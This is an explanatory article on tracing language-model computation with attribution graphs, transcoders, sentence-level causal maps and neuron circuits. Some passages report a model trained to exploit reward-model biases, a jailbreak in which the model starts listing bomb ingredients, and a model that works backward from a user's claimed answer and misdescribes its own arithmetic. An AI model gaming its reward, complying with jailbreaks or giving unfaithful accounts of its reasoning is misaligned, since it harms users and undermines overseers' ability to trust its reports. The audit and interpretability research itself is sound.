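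Some groups of features look odd outside the context of their prompt. In the graph for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one group contains features for the name "Michael", a feature for the full name, features for other celebrities and some polysemantic features. One polysemantic feature is more active on the word "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan", but the researchers included it because it contributes information about Jordan on this prompt.

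Grouping is harder because the features are narrower than the concepts people want to use. Ameisen and colleagues tested this with twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during". A true "say during" feature would be active on all twelve, but every feature they looked at was active on only some of them. The larger the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), the narrower its features seemed to be.

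Researchers call this feature splitting. It can also leave gaps in a broad feature when narrower features cover some of its cases. For example, a feature for US cities might be active on every city except New York and Los Angeles, which have their own features. A smaller CLT might have broader features, but it would also capture less of what the model computes. By grouping features, the analyst is partly putting back together what the CLT split up. These groups are hard to reuse on other prompts, which may activate different features from the same family. Two prompts may therefore share a mechanism without sharing features, and Lindsey and colleagues treat the amount of sharing they find as a lower bound.

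Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering algorithms that compared features by their decoders (what each feature writes into the model) or by their edges in the graph. Neither standard covered all the groups. We would expect this if analysts change their standard of similarity from one claim to the next, since an algorithm of this kind applies the same standard throughout.

They didn't measure how coherent their own groups were and left readers to judge. Patel and colleagues later measured the coherence of groups in 15 hand-annotated graphs published with the circuit-tracer library. They had a language model describe each group and then pick the group's one member from ten feature descriptions. It succeeded in 66.6 percent of cases, compared with 10 percent for guessing. By this measure the human groups usually have a recognisable theme, but the score also depends on how well the language model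 described them.

In the same comparison, the human annotators had formed an average of 6.6 groups containing 33.7 features in total. That is roughly 6 percent of the about 585 features in a graph pruned the way Patel and colleagues did it. Some of the ungrouped features are necessary but obvious, like those that register that a prompt is about arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues often left such features out of their diagrams on purpose, so they didn't measure how much of the output the finished diagrams account for.

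### Labelling mistakes on addition

Normally nobody can check a label against everything a feature does, because the snippets are only a sample. Two-digit addition is an exception. Ameisen and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99 and plotted each feature's activation for every pair of numbers, which gives a complete description of the feature for these prompts. The plot shows diagonal lines if the feature depends on the sum, and a grid if it depends on the last digits of the two numbers.

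The researchers report that they made numerous mistakes when they labelled these features from snippets alone. For example, they labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5" when it was actually for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". Both labels fit the snippets, because every such sum ends in 5. Only the plot shows that the feature stays inactive on other sums ending in 5, such as 7 + 8.

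The wrong label would hide a step in the computation. A feature's pre-activation is a sum of contributions, so if one contribution depends only on the first number and the other only on the second, then:

p(1,4) + p(2,3) = p(1,3) + p(2,4)

Here p(1,4) is the feature's pre-activation on 1 + 4, and so on. Both sides contain the same four contributions. Suppose the feature is active on 1 + 4 and on 2 + 3, as a "sum is 5" feature has to be. The left side is then high, so at least one term on the right must be high too. This means the feature is also active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, where the sum is not 5. The model therefore can't go directly from the two numbers to a general feature for their sum. It needs intermediate features for particular combinations, such as "6 + 9", which work like entries in a lookup table. An analyst who labels these features as sums would miss the lookup step.

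Ameisen and colleagues also had trouble telling apart features for rough sizes on different scales. They could not always tell whether a feature responded to only a few inputs or just seemed to because those inputs were so common in the dataset. They expect such problems to be much worse for the dozens of features related to refusing a request, and nobody can list all possible requests in a grid.

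Interventions do not always settle such questions. On 36 + 59, when the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. It looks as if the model got the final 8 by adding 9 and 9. By the same logic, suppressing the final 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91. The researchers advise readers to take this kind of interpretation "with a grain of salt".

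### Hours per graph

Lindsey and colleagues say that when a graph can be understood at all, a trained analyst may see the key mechanisms in less than ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours. Tests can take more time, which would explain why Anthropic gave a figure of a few hours per prompt in its summary for lay readers.

Later estimates are similar. Patel and colleagues give one to two researcher-hours for a full annotation, but they took that figure from Lindsey and colleagues. An experienced tracer needs about two hours per prompt, according to Neuronpedia's podcast, and a beginner would presumably need longer. These are rough figures from people who build or use the tools, and none seems to come from timing a group of analysts.

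An hour or two is not much for a research result. Without a graph, researchers have to guess a mechanism and then design an experiment to look for it. Lindsey and colleagues say that tracing takes drastically less time than starting a project from scratch. But tracing is slow as a routine check on a model, because each graph covers only one output token and a typical chatbot reply has hundreds. For the couplet, the researchers needed one graph for "rabbit" and another to find out why the model had written "like" earlier in the line.

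### One prompt in four

The estimate of one to two hours applies to prompts where the method works. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say the share is difficult to quantify precisely. They don't define "satisfying", so another team might get a different figure from the same graphs. If unsuccessful prompts took as long as successful ones, each success would take four to eight hours, not counting any tests. The real figure may be lower, since analysts can give up early on an unhelpful graph. Many failures come from parts of the computation that the graph omits, such as why attention moved a piece of information.

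Lindsey and colleagues published their successes, which they call "undoubtedly a biased sample". Their paper covers ten kinds of behaviour in one model, mostly with prompts of a sentence or two. They offer the cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist, and do not claim to know how common these are. For example, the model planned its rhyme in the "rabbit" couplet, but the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the CLT may have lacked features for the planned words.

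Even in the successful cases, the researchers say they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. There also still seem to be few hand-annotated graphs available for comparison, since Patel and colleagues used 15 in 2026.

This limits what the method can contribute to a safety audit, in which someone checks a model for problems such as deception or hidden goals, ideally before its release. Lindsey and colleagues tried it on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had learned to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One such flaw was a preference for chocolate in recipes, even where it doesn't belong. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". In the graph, features for reward-model biases promoted this answer only weakly, while features for ordinary recipe contexts, such as herbs, promoted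 it more strongly. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables".

In this case the researchers knew which biases the training had instilled, so they could choose a prompt that would bring one out. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for would have to choose among countless prompts, each of which takes an hour or more to analyze. Lindsey and colleagues say there is a "very significant likelihood" that their method would miss an important safety problem, and that finding nothing in an audit would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe.

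An audit that finds nothing can be only modest evidence that a model has no hidden goal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an auditor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden goal, and that the audit would detect an existing goal one time in four. The chance that the goal exists and the audit misses it is 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075, and the chance that there is no goal is 0.9. If the audit finds nothing, the probability of a hidden goal is therefore 0.075 / 0.975, or about 7.7 percent, only slightly below the initial 10 percent.

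## From one predicted token to a whole conversation

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the capital of the state containing Dallas, receives a short paragraph about Austin, and then asks how the model found the answer. The graph for the word "Austin" covers only one step. It doesn't show why the model also described the city, where any further facts came from, or whether the model's explanation of its method is true. A conversation map would have to cover all of this in a form the user can read.

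### What the map would contain

The case studies of Lindsey and colleagues already show much of what such a map would contain, though each covers only a short prompt. In a medical example, they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the symptoms and test results of a woman 30 weeks pregnant and asked which one other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances. In the graph, the main step between the prompt and this answer was preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never mentions. The features for pregnancy contributed by far the most to this step, followed by those for blood pressure and then those for her other symptoms. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model instead suggested decreased appetite, which fits the other diagnosis in the graph, a disorder of the gallbladder or bile ducts. A doctor could use a map of this exchange to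 see which details influenced the suggestion and which unstated diagnosis led to it.

A map should also show where the model selected a word before writing it. In the couplet ending in "rabbit", the "rabbit" features at the line break also appear in the graph for the earlier word "like" in the same line as "rabbit", where they promote features for comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the middle of the line changed to suit the ending "habit". Interventions on these features worked only at the line break. The researchers also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70 percent of the time. The map would therefore have to connect the wording of a line to a position before the line began.

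To explain an invented fact, the map may have to include features that did not activate. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default in any chat. The model doesn't recognise the name Michael Batkin, so when the researchers asked which sport he plays, these features stayed active and the model apologised. Michael Jordan's name activates features for known people and known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" features. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, the model named seemingly random sports, including chess.

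The same mechanism seems to cause an error that the model makes without any intervention. When the researchers asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. The "known answer" features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Apparently, recognising the name was enough to stop the model from declining. The evidence is incomplete, because activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and many of the interventions had to be far stronger than the features' normal activity.

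Refusals can depend on how the model combines different parts of a conversation. In the jailbreak with the hidden word "bomb", the user's message contained the request for instructions, but the word first appeared in Claude's reply. Features for making a bomb were inactive on that word and became active only after Claude had written "To make a bomb". When the researchers activated one of these features earlier, on the word "BOMB", Claude could refuse at once. Activating features for the word "bomb" in general never made refusal the most likely outcome, however strongly the researchers activated them. The model seems to have had both the request and the word but failed to combine them in time.

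The rest of that reply also depended on grammar, over a series of predictions that no single graph covers. After "To make a bomb", the model had about a 5 percent chance of writing "I" and going on to refuse. Once it had written "potassium", it almost always continued the list of ingredients to the end of the clause or sentence.

Using a map to check the model's stated reasoning requires comparing what the model wrote with what it computed, sometimes in different turns. In the conversation about 36 + 59, the graph for "95" contained the same kinds of features as the graph for the bare sum, including the lookup features, but in the next turn the model said it had carried the one. In the cosine example, the mismatch is within one reply. The user claimed that the final answer was 4, and the model still had to multiply the cosine by 5, so it wrote 0.8 for the cosine to reach 4. When the researchers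 changed the user's claim, the model's reasoning consistently led to the new answer. On a square root that the model could work out, it always got the correct result, whatever the user had claimed. As in the test with the soup ingredient, the researchers already had a clear guess about what they would find.

### One reply, hundreds of graphs

Each of these findings rests on a few graphs that specialists chose and read. A graph explains one output position, so explaining a whole reply of 300 tokens, or a few short paragraphs, needs 300 graphs. The table below gives a rough budget, based on the one to two hours a trained analyst needs per graph and the $0.05 to $0.60 that Patel and colleagues report for having a language model describe and group the features. The last column is for 4,208 tokens, the average length of the written reasoning that Bogdan, Macar and colleagues studied in *Thought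 Anchors* (2025).

| | Reply of 300 tokens | Reasoning of 4,208 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Expert time | 300–600 hours | 4,208–8,416 hours |
| Automatic annotation | $15–$180 | $210–$2,525 |

One person working by hand would need 7 to 15 working weeks for the short reply and at least two years for the reasoning text. The prices for doing this automatically, which look affordable, come from short prompts and a model with 2 billion parameters. The lower price is for graphs cut down to between 40 and 80 features, and the higher price is for graphs with about 585. Neither price includes computing the graphs or testing the results on the model. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* gives a time of 20 minutes per graph for a question about an image. At that rate, 300 graphs would take 100 hours on one H100.

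Even if someone did all this, the result would be 300 separate diagrams. Patel and colleagues' program forms about eight groups in one of the larger graphs, so at that rate the reader would have some 2,500 groups to read. The program also labels each graph separately, so it might label the same features "Texas" in one diagram and "Southern states" in the next.

### Choosing which tokens to explain

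Most tokens in a reply don't need their own graph. Lindsey and colleagues studied why Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed. They traced back from the word "I", because the model is trained to begin refusals with "I apologize". For the model that had learned to please reward models, they chose the word "And", where it began an unrequested second verse about the poem it had just written. Suppressing the features for reward-model biases at that point lowered the probability of such a verse from about 48 percent to about 12 percent. In both cases, a person had found the token by reading the reply.

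Simple rules for automating this choice would miss some of the best examples. Patel and colleagues built graphs for 1,000 short Wikipedia passages and tried to leave out stop words (very common words such as "and") and tokens that the model predicted with near certainty. In a conversation, the same filter would probably drop "I", "And" and "like", which were all informative in Lindsey and colleagues' work. Ameisen and colleagues kept "boring" tokens out of a test by excluding those the model predicted with more than 80 percent confidence, a limit that would exclude even "Austin".

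A program could instead annotate many graphs cheaply and pick out the interesting ones. Patel and colleagues had a language model rate their 1,000 annotated graphs, then reviewed the top ten themselves and found two interesting. At roughly $0.05 per graph, the annotation cost about $50, or $25 per interesting graph. One of the two was for the passage "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which the small Gemma 2 continued with "Fork". Many features for rivers were active, although the passage doesn't mention water. When the researchers let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". This looks like planning, but only an intervention could confirm that the river features influenced the later words.

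The token that needs explaining may also be one the model didn't write. After "To make a bomb", the natural question is why Claude didn't refuse. A graph traced back from "I", which had only a 5 percent probability, would be more relevant to that question than one traced back from "mix". A map would therefore need a way to find likely points where the reply could have changed course but didn't, because they aren't visible in the transcript.

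### Joining the graphs

The 300 graphs of a reply overlap because attention only moves information forward. Nothing the model writes later can change what it computed at "Dallas", so a feature at that position has the same activation in all 300 graphs, and the same edges to other features in the shared text. The graphs end in different outputs, so they differ in how much influence each node has and which nodes survive pruning. In principle, a program could compute one large graph for the whole conversation, with logit nodes at every position of the reply, and describe each feature only once. That would remove much of the duplicated work in the budget above.

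The program could then connect two outputs wherever they depend on the same node. In the couplet, "like" and "rabbit" would be connected through the "rabbit" features at the line break, which influence both words. The graph for "rabbit" alone would show that the model had planned the ending, while the joined graph would also show that the plan shaped the words leading up to it.

Lindsey and colleagues describe a pattern that could make joined graphs more manageable. In many of their pruned graphs, the last position has nodes at all layers, while earlier positions have nodes only at the early layers. Much of the computation for a token therefore seems to happen at the position where the model predicts it, after attention has brought in the information needed. If this also applies to longer texts, each new token would mainly add nodes at that position and some links to earlier ones. But a node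 that slightly influences each of a hundred tokens could fall below the pruning threshold in every graph and disappear from the map, so pruning would have to be based on influence across the whole reply.

### When the model reads its own words

Each token the model writes becomes part of its input, so the graph for a late token often leads back to words from the model's own reply. An explanation that ends there is incomplete because it doesn't show why the model wrote those words. For example, the program has to continue from the input node for "like" to the graph that explains why the model wrote "like".

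*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) proposes a method for tracing how tokens influence one another across a prompt and reply. The nodes of its graphs are the tokens of both texts, and edges run from each token to the later ones it influenced. Unlike Anthropic's similarly named graphs, these contain no internal features. The user can choose how to measure the influence between tokens. The program then calculates how much a prompt token contributed to a reply token by adding up the prompt token's effects through all the text in between.

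Suppose, using invented numbers, that a user's hint accounts for 0.1 of the direct influence on the final answer, and an intermediate result in the reply accounts for 0.6. The hint also accounts for 0.7 of the influence on that intermediate result. If shares multiply along a path, as they do in an attribution graph, the hint's total share in the answer is 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.52. An analyst who looked only at the last step would find 0.1 and conclude that the hint hardly mattered.

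The reply also depends on chance, because a chatbot usually draws each token at random according to its probabilities. The graph explains the probabilities but not the draw. In the jailbreak, the model continued with "potassium" after the word "mix" 56 percent of the time, and it avoided giving instructions in about 30 percent of continuations. No feature explains why one particular user received the "potassium" reply. An accurate map would mark the places where a different draw could have changed the reply, and finding them requires generating the reply many times.

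### Causal maps between sentences

Bogdan and colleagues do this systematically. They argue that a single prediction is too fine-grained a unit for explaining a model that reads its own output, so they use sentences instead. Their main model is a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1, which writes out long reasoning before it answers. They chose ten hard mathematics problems that it solves between 25 and 75 percent of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect attempt at each. These 20 texts average 144 sentences.

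To measure the importance of a sentence S, the researchers let the model continue 100 times from just before S and 100 times from just after it, and compare the final answers:

importance(S) = KL( p(answer | S replaced) ‖ p(answer | S kept) )

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero if they are identical. When the model continues from just before S, it may write much the same sentence again, which reveals little about whether S was needed. The researchers therefore count only continuations whose new sentence differs in meaning from S, as judged by a program that compares sentences numerically.

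An older method interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer immediately. By that measure, calculations are the most important sentences. When the model is free to continue, sentences that make a plan or express doubt matter more than calculations and recalled facts, probably because a calculation often follows from a plan, so the model would have reached it anyway. For example, the model had to work out how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It assumed that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, which gives 20. (The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary.) The multiplication produces 20, but the error comes from counting four for every digit. A map that gave the multiplication the thickest arrow would describe the last step accurately but wouldn't help a reader find the error.

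This method needs no access to the model's internals, but it takes a lot of computation. Explaining a text of 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens requires up to 14,400 continuations. If these are on average half as long as the full text, the model has to write about 30 million tokens.

Bogdan and colleagues also tried two methods that use the model's internals and need less computation. One finds attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences, and these sentences again tend to be plans, doubts and self-checks. The other blocks all attention to one sentence and measures how much the predictions in each later sentence change. The results correlate only weakly with those from resampling, at 0.22 for the attention heads and 0.20 for blocking, though the figure for blocking rises to 0.34 for pairs of sentences less than five apart. The researchers consider the figures for blocking substantial,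 since the methods measure partly different things and resampling is noisy. But with correlations this low, many of the arrows in a map would depend on the method used.

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) applied the attention-head method to a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family and also found many planning and self-reflective sentences among the influential ones. This supports the attention pattern, but it isn't independent evidence that those sentences cause what follows.

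*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) raises another problem. Blocking a sentence changes the model's predictions at a later position, but this change doesn't measure the effect on the particular sentence the model wrote there. Bogdan and colleagues also block only one sentence at a time. If the model has stated a result twice, blocking either statement alone may change little, so both would look unimportant. *Local Causal Attribution* fits a causal model that can also learn from experiments that remove several parts at once.

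Sentence maps don't show the concepts behind a sentence, such as preeclampsia in the medical example, or show by themselves that a stated calculation never took place. Their best use may be to narrow the search. If the outcome depends mainly on five of 144 sentences, an analyst could build attribution graphs for only the tokens in those five.

### Merging repeated structure and adding levels

A map would be unreadable if it repeated the same mechanism at every token. Lindsey and colleagues often find one feature active at many neighbouring positions with similar edges, and a program could easily draw these as one node. Other features are active throughout a conversation. In the model trained to please reward models, a feature for the biases of such models was active in all 100 short chats that the researchers tested, but in only one of the same texts without the chat format. The map could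 show such a feature once and mark it as active throughout the conversation.

Recognising the same mechanism in two different passages is harder. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. A program that compared pruned graphs would therefore miss half of these shared features.

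Merging can also combine computations that should stay separate. *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) studied a standard task in which the model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Earlier work had looked for one circuit for the whole task. This study traced each prompt separately in three models and found that the circuit changed with the structure of the prompt, although the graphs fell into a small number of clusters. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) criticises earlier automatic methods for assuming that a circuit is the same at every token position. In a conversation, that assumption could merge the "Texas" step behind the first answer with a later mention of Texas that played no part in it.

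Even identical features can have different roles. When Claude completes a line of code with the value of (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 promote the answer "9", as they would for a simple sum. They also pass 9 on to the multiplication, and the model correctly writes 27. The description of a merged node labelled "4 + 5 = 9" would need to include both roles.

Even after merging, the map contains too much to show in one picture, so it needs several levels of detail. For the Dallas conversation, the top level might link the user's question to the sentence about Austin. Opening that link would show the chain from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin", and opening "Texas" would show its features, with the results of any interventions. Ameisen and colleagues describe today's features as "flat" and think that features at several levels of abstraction will be necessary.

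Some tools already cover the upper levels. Bogdan and colleagues have an online viewer for links between sentences. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025) developed MExGen, a multi-level method that scores how much different parts of the input influenced the output in tasks such as summarising a long document. Neither tool identifies the features that carried the influence. To connect the levels, a program would have to find which features account for a link between two sentences. The sentence methods agree only weakly, which suggests that the links themselves are still uncertain.

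### What happens as the text gets longer

With about a hundred active features at each token position, the number of possible edges grows with the square of the text's length and soon becomes unmanageable. The rough calculation below assumes four bytes per entry in a full table of edges. The last column gives the share of features that fits within the default limit of 7,500 in Hanna and colleagues' library.

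| Length in tokens | Active features | Possible edges | Memory for edges | Share within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (the Dallas prompt) | 1,000 | 500,000 | 4 MB | 100% |
| 300 | 30,000 | 450 million | 3.6 GB | 25% |
| 4,208 | 420,800 | 89 billion | 708 GB | 1.8% |
| 100,000 | 10 million | 50 trillion | 400 TB | 0.075% |

The full table for one reasoning text would be far too large for a single H100's memory, and a long conversation with several documents attached could reach the last row. The partial version of the algorithm needs much less memory because it follows only the nodes that seem most influential so far. Its selection of nodes may be good enough for a single output, but for a whole reply it would have to work for hundreds of outputs that depend on different parts of the text.

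The unexplained part can grow too, because a conversation has longer chains of cause and effect. The graph for "Examiner interviews are available via" had a replacement score of 0.61. Suppose a word in the user's message influences one word in the reply, which influences a second, which influences a third, and each step has this score. Then only 0.61³, or about 23 percent, of the influence along the chain runs entirely through features. After five steps, it is about 8 percent. Real scores vary from token to token, so this is only an illustration, but a map could look nearly complete at every token and still explain little of how the user's first message led to the model's last sentence.

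## Which internal units to trace: learned features or neurons

The replacement score of 0.61 in that calculation depends on both the transcoder and the model. On an example prompt where a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reached 0.61, Ameisen and colleagues got only 0.37 with single-layer transcoders, whose features write only to their own layer. At that score, 0.37³, or about 5 percent, of the influence along a chain of three steps would run entirely through features. A graph made of the model's own neurons needs no error nodes for the MLP layers, because it doesn't approximate those layers. But it usually needs many nodes, and until recently most researchers expected those nodes to be uninterpretable.

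The choice of unit also determines what an edge in the graph means and how much work is needed before computing the first graph.

### What cross-layer transcoders cost and what they add

A feature in a single-layer transcoder has one encoder and one decoder. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for a 20-layer model, a feature has 10.5 decoders on average, so it has nearly six times as many parameters. Ameisen and colleagues estimate training times for CLTs on the two Gemma 2 models that amount to about nine days and more than five months on one H100. Using more chips would shorten the training time but not lower the total cost.

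Developers also have to train a separate cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for each model. This may explain why the circuit-tracer library offers CLTs for only three models but single-layer transcoders for many more.

In return, CLTs produce shorter paths, averaging 2.3 in Ameisen and colleagues' comparison, versus 3.7 with single-layer transcoders. CLTs also did better in the test without error terms, where the largest one matched the 18-layer model's next token about half the time. The researchers concluded that the gain in readability justified the extra resources. But even the largest CLTs left reconstruction errors of 11.5 to 21.7 percent.

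### What a shorter path can hide

Shorter paths are easier to read, but they can misrepresent the model. For example, a prompt might require the model to get from "Copenhagen" to "Denmark". Suppose layers 3, 5 and 8 each strengthen the representation of Copenhagen in the residual stream, and layer 10 then looks up the country. With single-layer transcoders, the graph would contain three Copenhagen features in a row, followed by a feature that reads Copenhagen and writes Denmark.

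A CLT can replace the three Copenhagen features with one at layer 3, which loses little. But the CLT is trained only to match the output of every MLP layer, not to compute it the way the model does. Since Copenhagen at layer 3 usually leads to Denmark at layer 10, the layer-3 feature can learn to write Denmark directly into layer 10's output. The graph would then go from Copenhagen to Denmark in one step and omit the model's lookup at layer 10.

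An analyst who trusted this graph would place the lookup seven layers too early. They would also expect the model to reach Denmark even if someone removed Copenhagen from the stream at layer 9, but removing it would prevent the lookup in the original model. The same doubt applies to the shortcut from "Dallas" to "say Austin" in Lindsey and colleagues' graph, because a CLT could also produce that edge by skipping a step. Single-layer transcoders can't skip layers this way, though they may still compute a layer's output differently from the MLP they replace.

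### Finding a circuit among neurons

Ameisen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the rest of their procedure would also work with neurons and still produce useful insights. They tested neurons only by switching off all those below a certain activation and checking how often the model still predicted the same token. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, object that nobody had run the tracing algorithm with neurons in place of CLT features. The objection is reasonable, since a strongly active neuron may have little effect on a particular output. Ameisen and colleagues also found that influence predicts the effect of deleting a feature better than activation does.

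Arora and colleagues, from Stanford University and the research lab Transluce, ran a similar test on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They used a standard set of sentences in which the verb must agree with its subject. The model should continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". In harder versions, other words come between subject and verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each of four sentence patterns, the researchers used 300 pairs of sentences to search for a circuit and tested it on 40 other pairs.

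The test keeps the neurons in the circuit C as they are and sets all others to their average activation. It then measures m, the difference between the logits of the correct and the incorrect verb:

faithfulness(C) = ( m(only C kept) − m(none kept) ) / ( m(all kept) − m(none kept) )

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the difference is 4 in the normal model, 0 with every neuron set to its average, and 3.6 with only the circuit intact. The faithfulness is then 0.9. A second measure sets the circuit's neurons to their averages and leaves the rest intact. If the circuit contains all the relevant neurons, the result should be close to 0. Arora and colleagues call this measure completeness, but it is different from the completeness score of an attribution graph, where a high value is good.

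Earlier comparisons made neurons look like poor units to trace, partly because they treated the individual numbers in an MLP layer's output as neurons. An MLP layer first computes one activation per neuron. It then multiplies each activation by that neuron's fixed list of numbers and adds up the results to form its output, so each number in the output mixes contributions from all the neurons in the layer. When Arora and colleagues used the activations instead, the circuits became about 100 times smaller.

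They also changed how they ranked the neurons. The usual method, integrated gradients, moves a neuron's activation in small steps from its value on one sentence to its value on the other, and measures the effect at each step. It took ten backward passes in their setup and can be imprecise. RelP, which Jafari and colleagues developed at the same time, needs one:

score(n) = ( a(n) − a′(n) ) × g(n)

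Here a(n) is the neuron's activation on the original sentence and a′(n) is its activation on the counterpart. The gradient g(n) is how much m would rise if the activation rose by one, calculated in a linear version of the model. To make the model linear, RelP fixes the attention patterns and normalisation denominators, as Ameisen and colleagues do. It also has to make the neurons themselves linear, because no transcoder replaces them.

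In Llama and most other current models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, one of which acts as a gate. RelP holds the curved part of the gate's function constant and then applies the "half rule", which gives each number half the credit for the product. If the numbers are 2 and 3, an ordinary gradient would credit each with the full product of 6, for a total of 12, whereas the half rule credits each with 3. The credit then adds up to the right total at every layer, although the equal split is a convention rather than something measured in the model.

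With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both measures, and the neuron circuits were about as small as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. The researchers ran these final tests on the original model, not the linear version. Results on two Gemma 2 models supported the same conclusion. RelP also did well when the researchers dropped the counterpart sentences and set a′(n) to zero. This matters for tracing conversations because a user's message doesn't come with a near-identical counterpart.

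The result has limits. The comparison was with sparse autoencoders, so it doesn't show that neurons do as well as CLTs. Verb agreement is also a much simpler task than most of what happens in a conversation. A circuit needs edges as well as neurons, and when the researchers started from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons and kept about a tenth of the possible edges, faithfulness was just over 80 percent.

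### The Dallas circuit in neurons

Arora and colleagues then repeated the Dallas experiment on the chat version of the same Llama model, using 50 questions about state capitals. They kept every neuron that accounted for at least 0.5 percent of the combined logits of the five most likely next tokens, except 12 they excluded by hand. This left 257 neurons for Dallas.

The researchers picked 23 of these neurons that had especially meaningful descriptions, written by a language model in an earlier project. The neurons fell into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues had found the same categories in a different model with different units, which is good evidence that the two-step route isn't an artifact of the CLT. When Arora and colleagues strengthened or suppressed each group, the model's most likely answer changed for every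 group except "state". When they suppressed the "Texas" neurons, the model named the capitals of other states.

One "say a capital" neuron had a surprisingly large effect. The researchers varied its activation between zero and twice its normal value across the 50 questions. For most questions, this could change the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

The experiment shows that a neuron graph can contain a readable circuit, but not that the whole graph is readable. A person chose the 23 neurons because they had meaningful descriptions, and the diagram leaves out the other 234. Even some of the chosen neurons only partly fit their groups. One in the "Dallas" group mainly responds to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group promotes words ending in "un". Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for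 a person to interpret easily, so they built the ADAG pipeline.

Still, the method removes the largest piece of upfront work. Anyone who has a model's weights can start tracing immediately, without training a transcoder or fitting one into memory. They could also compare versions of a model from different stages of its training, which would otherwise take extra work for each version.

### How many jobs a neuron has

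The value of this saving depends on how many neurons people can understand. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) take the traditional view that neurons commonly respond to several distinct concepts. Their system uses several AI agents to split a neuron's activity into components and group these by meaning. Nick Cammarata argues in an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that most neurons don't need to be split up this way. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability start-up Goodfire, co-wrote some of the early papers that convinced the field of the traditional view.

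The most famous tangled neuron, in the image model InceptionV1, responds to both cats and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape they share. It also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes suppress it, according to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*. He explains most of the remaining cases by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's role branches out during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy", so the combination would seem arbitrary to someone who hadn't seen the middle stage.

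Cammarata's main figure for language models comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The audit counts a gated neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles, because each may have its own role. He estimates that about 90 percent of poles have one main role, often with small related offshoots, that about 7 percent have two related roles, and that he and his colleagues don't yet understand the other 2 to 4 percent. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters.

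Many readers compared the 90 percent with a figure from 2023, when a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable. Zvi Mowshowitz warns on his blog thezvi that the two figures don't measure the same thing. In 2023, GPT-4 wrote a short description of each of the roughly 307,000 neurons in the older model GPT-2 XL. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* recounts that a neuron counted as interpretable only if its description explained more than half of the variance in its activation, and that 5,203 neurons met this standard. A neuron with a single function could easily fail this test if GPT-4 described it poorly.

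Cammarata later went back to GPT-2 XL with current AI tools and judged that about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Sampling chance could shift that figure by about four points either way. Since the figure reached 70 percent without a change of model, most of the increase from 1.7 to 90 percent came from better tools and a different question.

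Cammarata says the share of neurons that aren't arbitrary mixtures depends on where one sets the threshold for weak activations and what one regards as "one thing". For example, a neuron for the Titanic is also weakly active on other voyages and on steam engines. The tool had listed unrelated functions for this neuron, but he found that it was often predicting the word "boat". The tool had missed this because it analyzed only the preceding text. When he considers only strong activations, he puts the share at closer to 97 percent, but he says the samples were relatively small.

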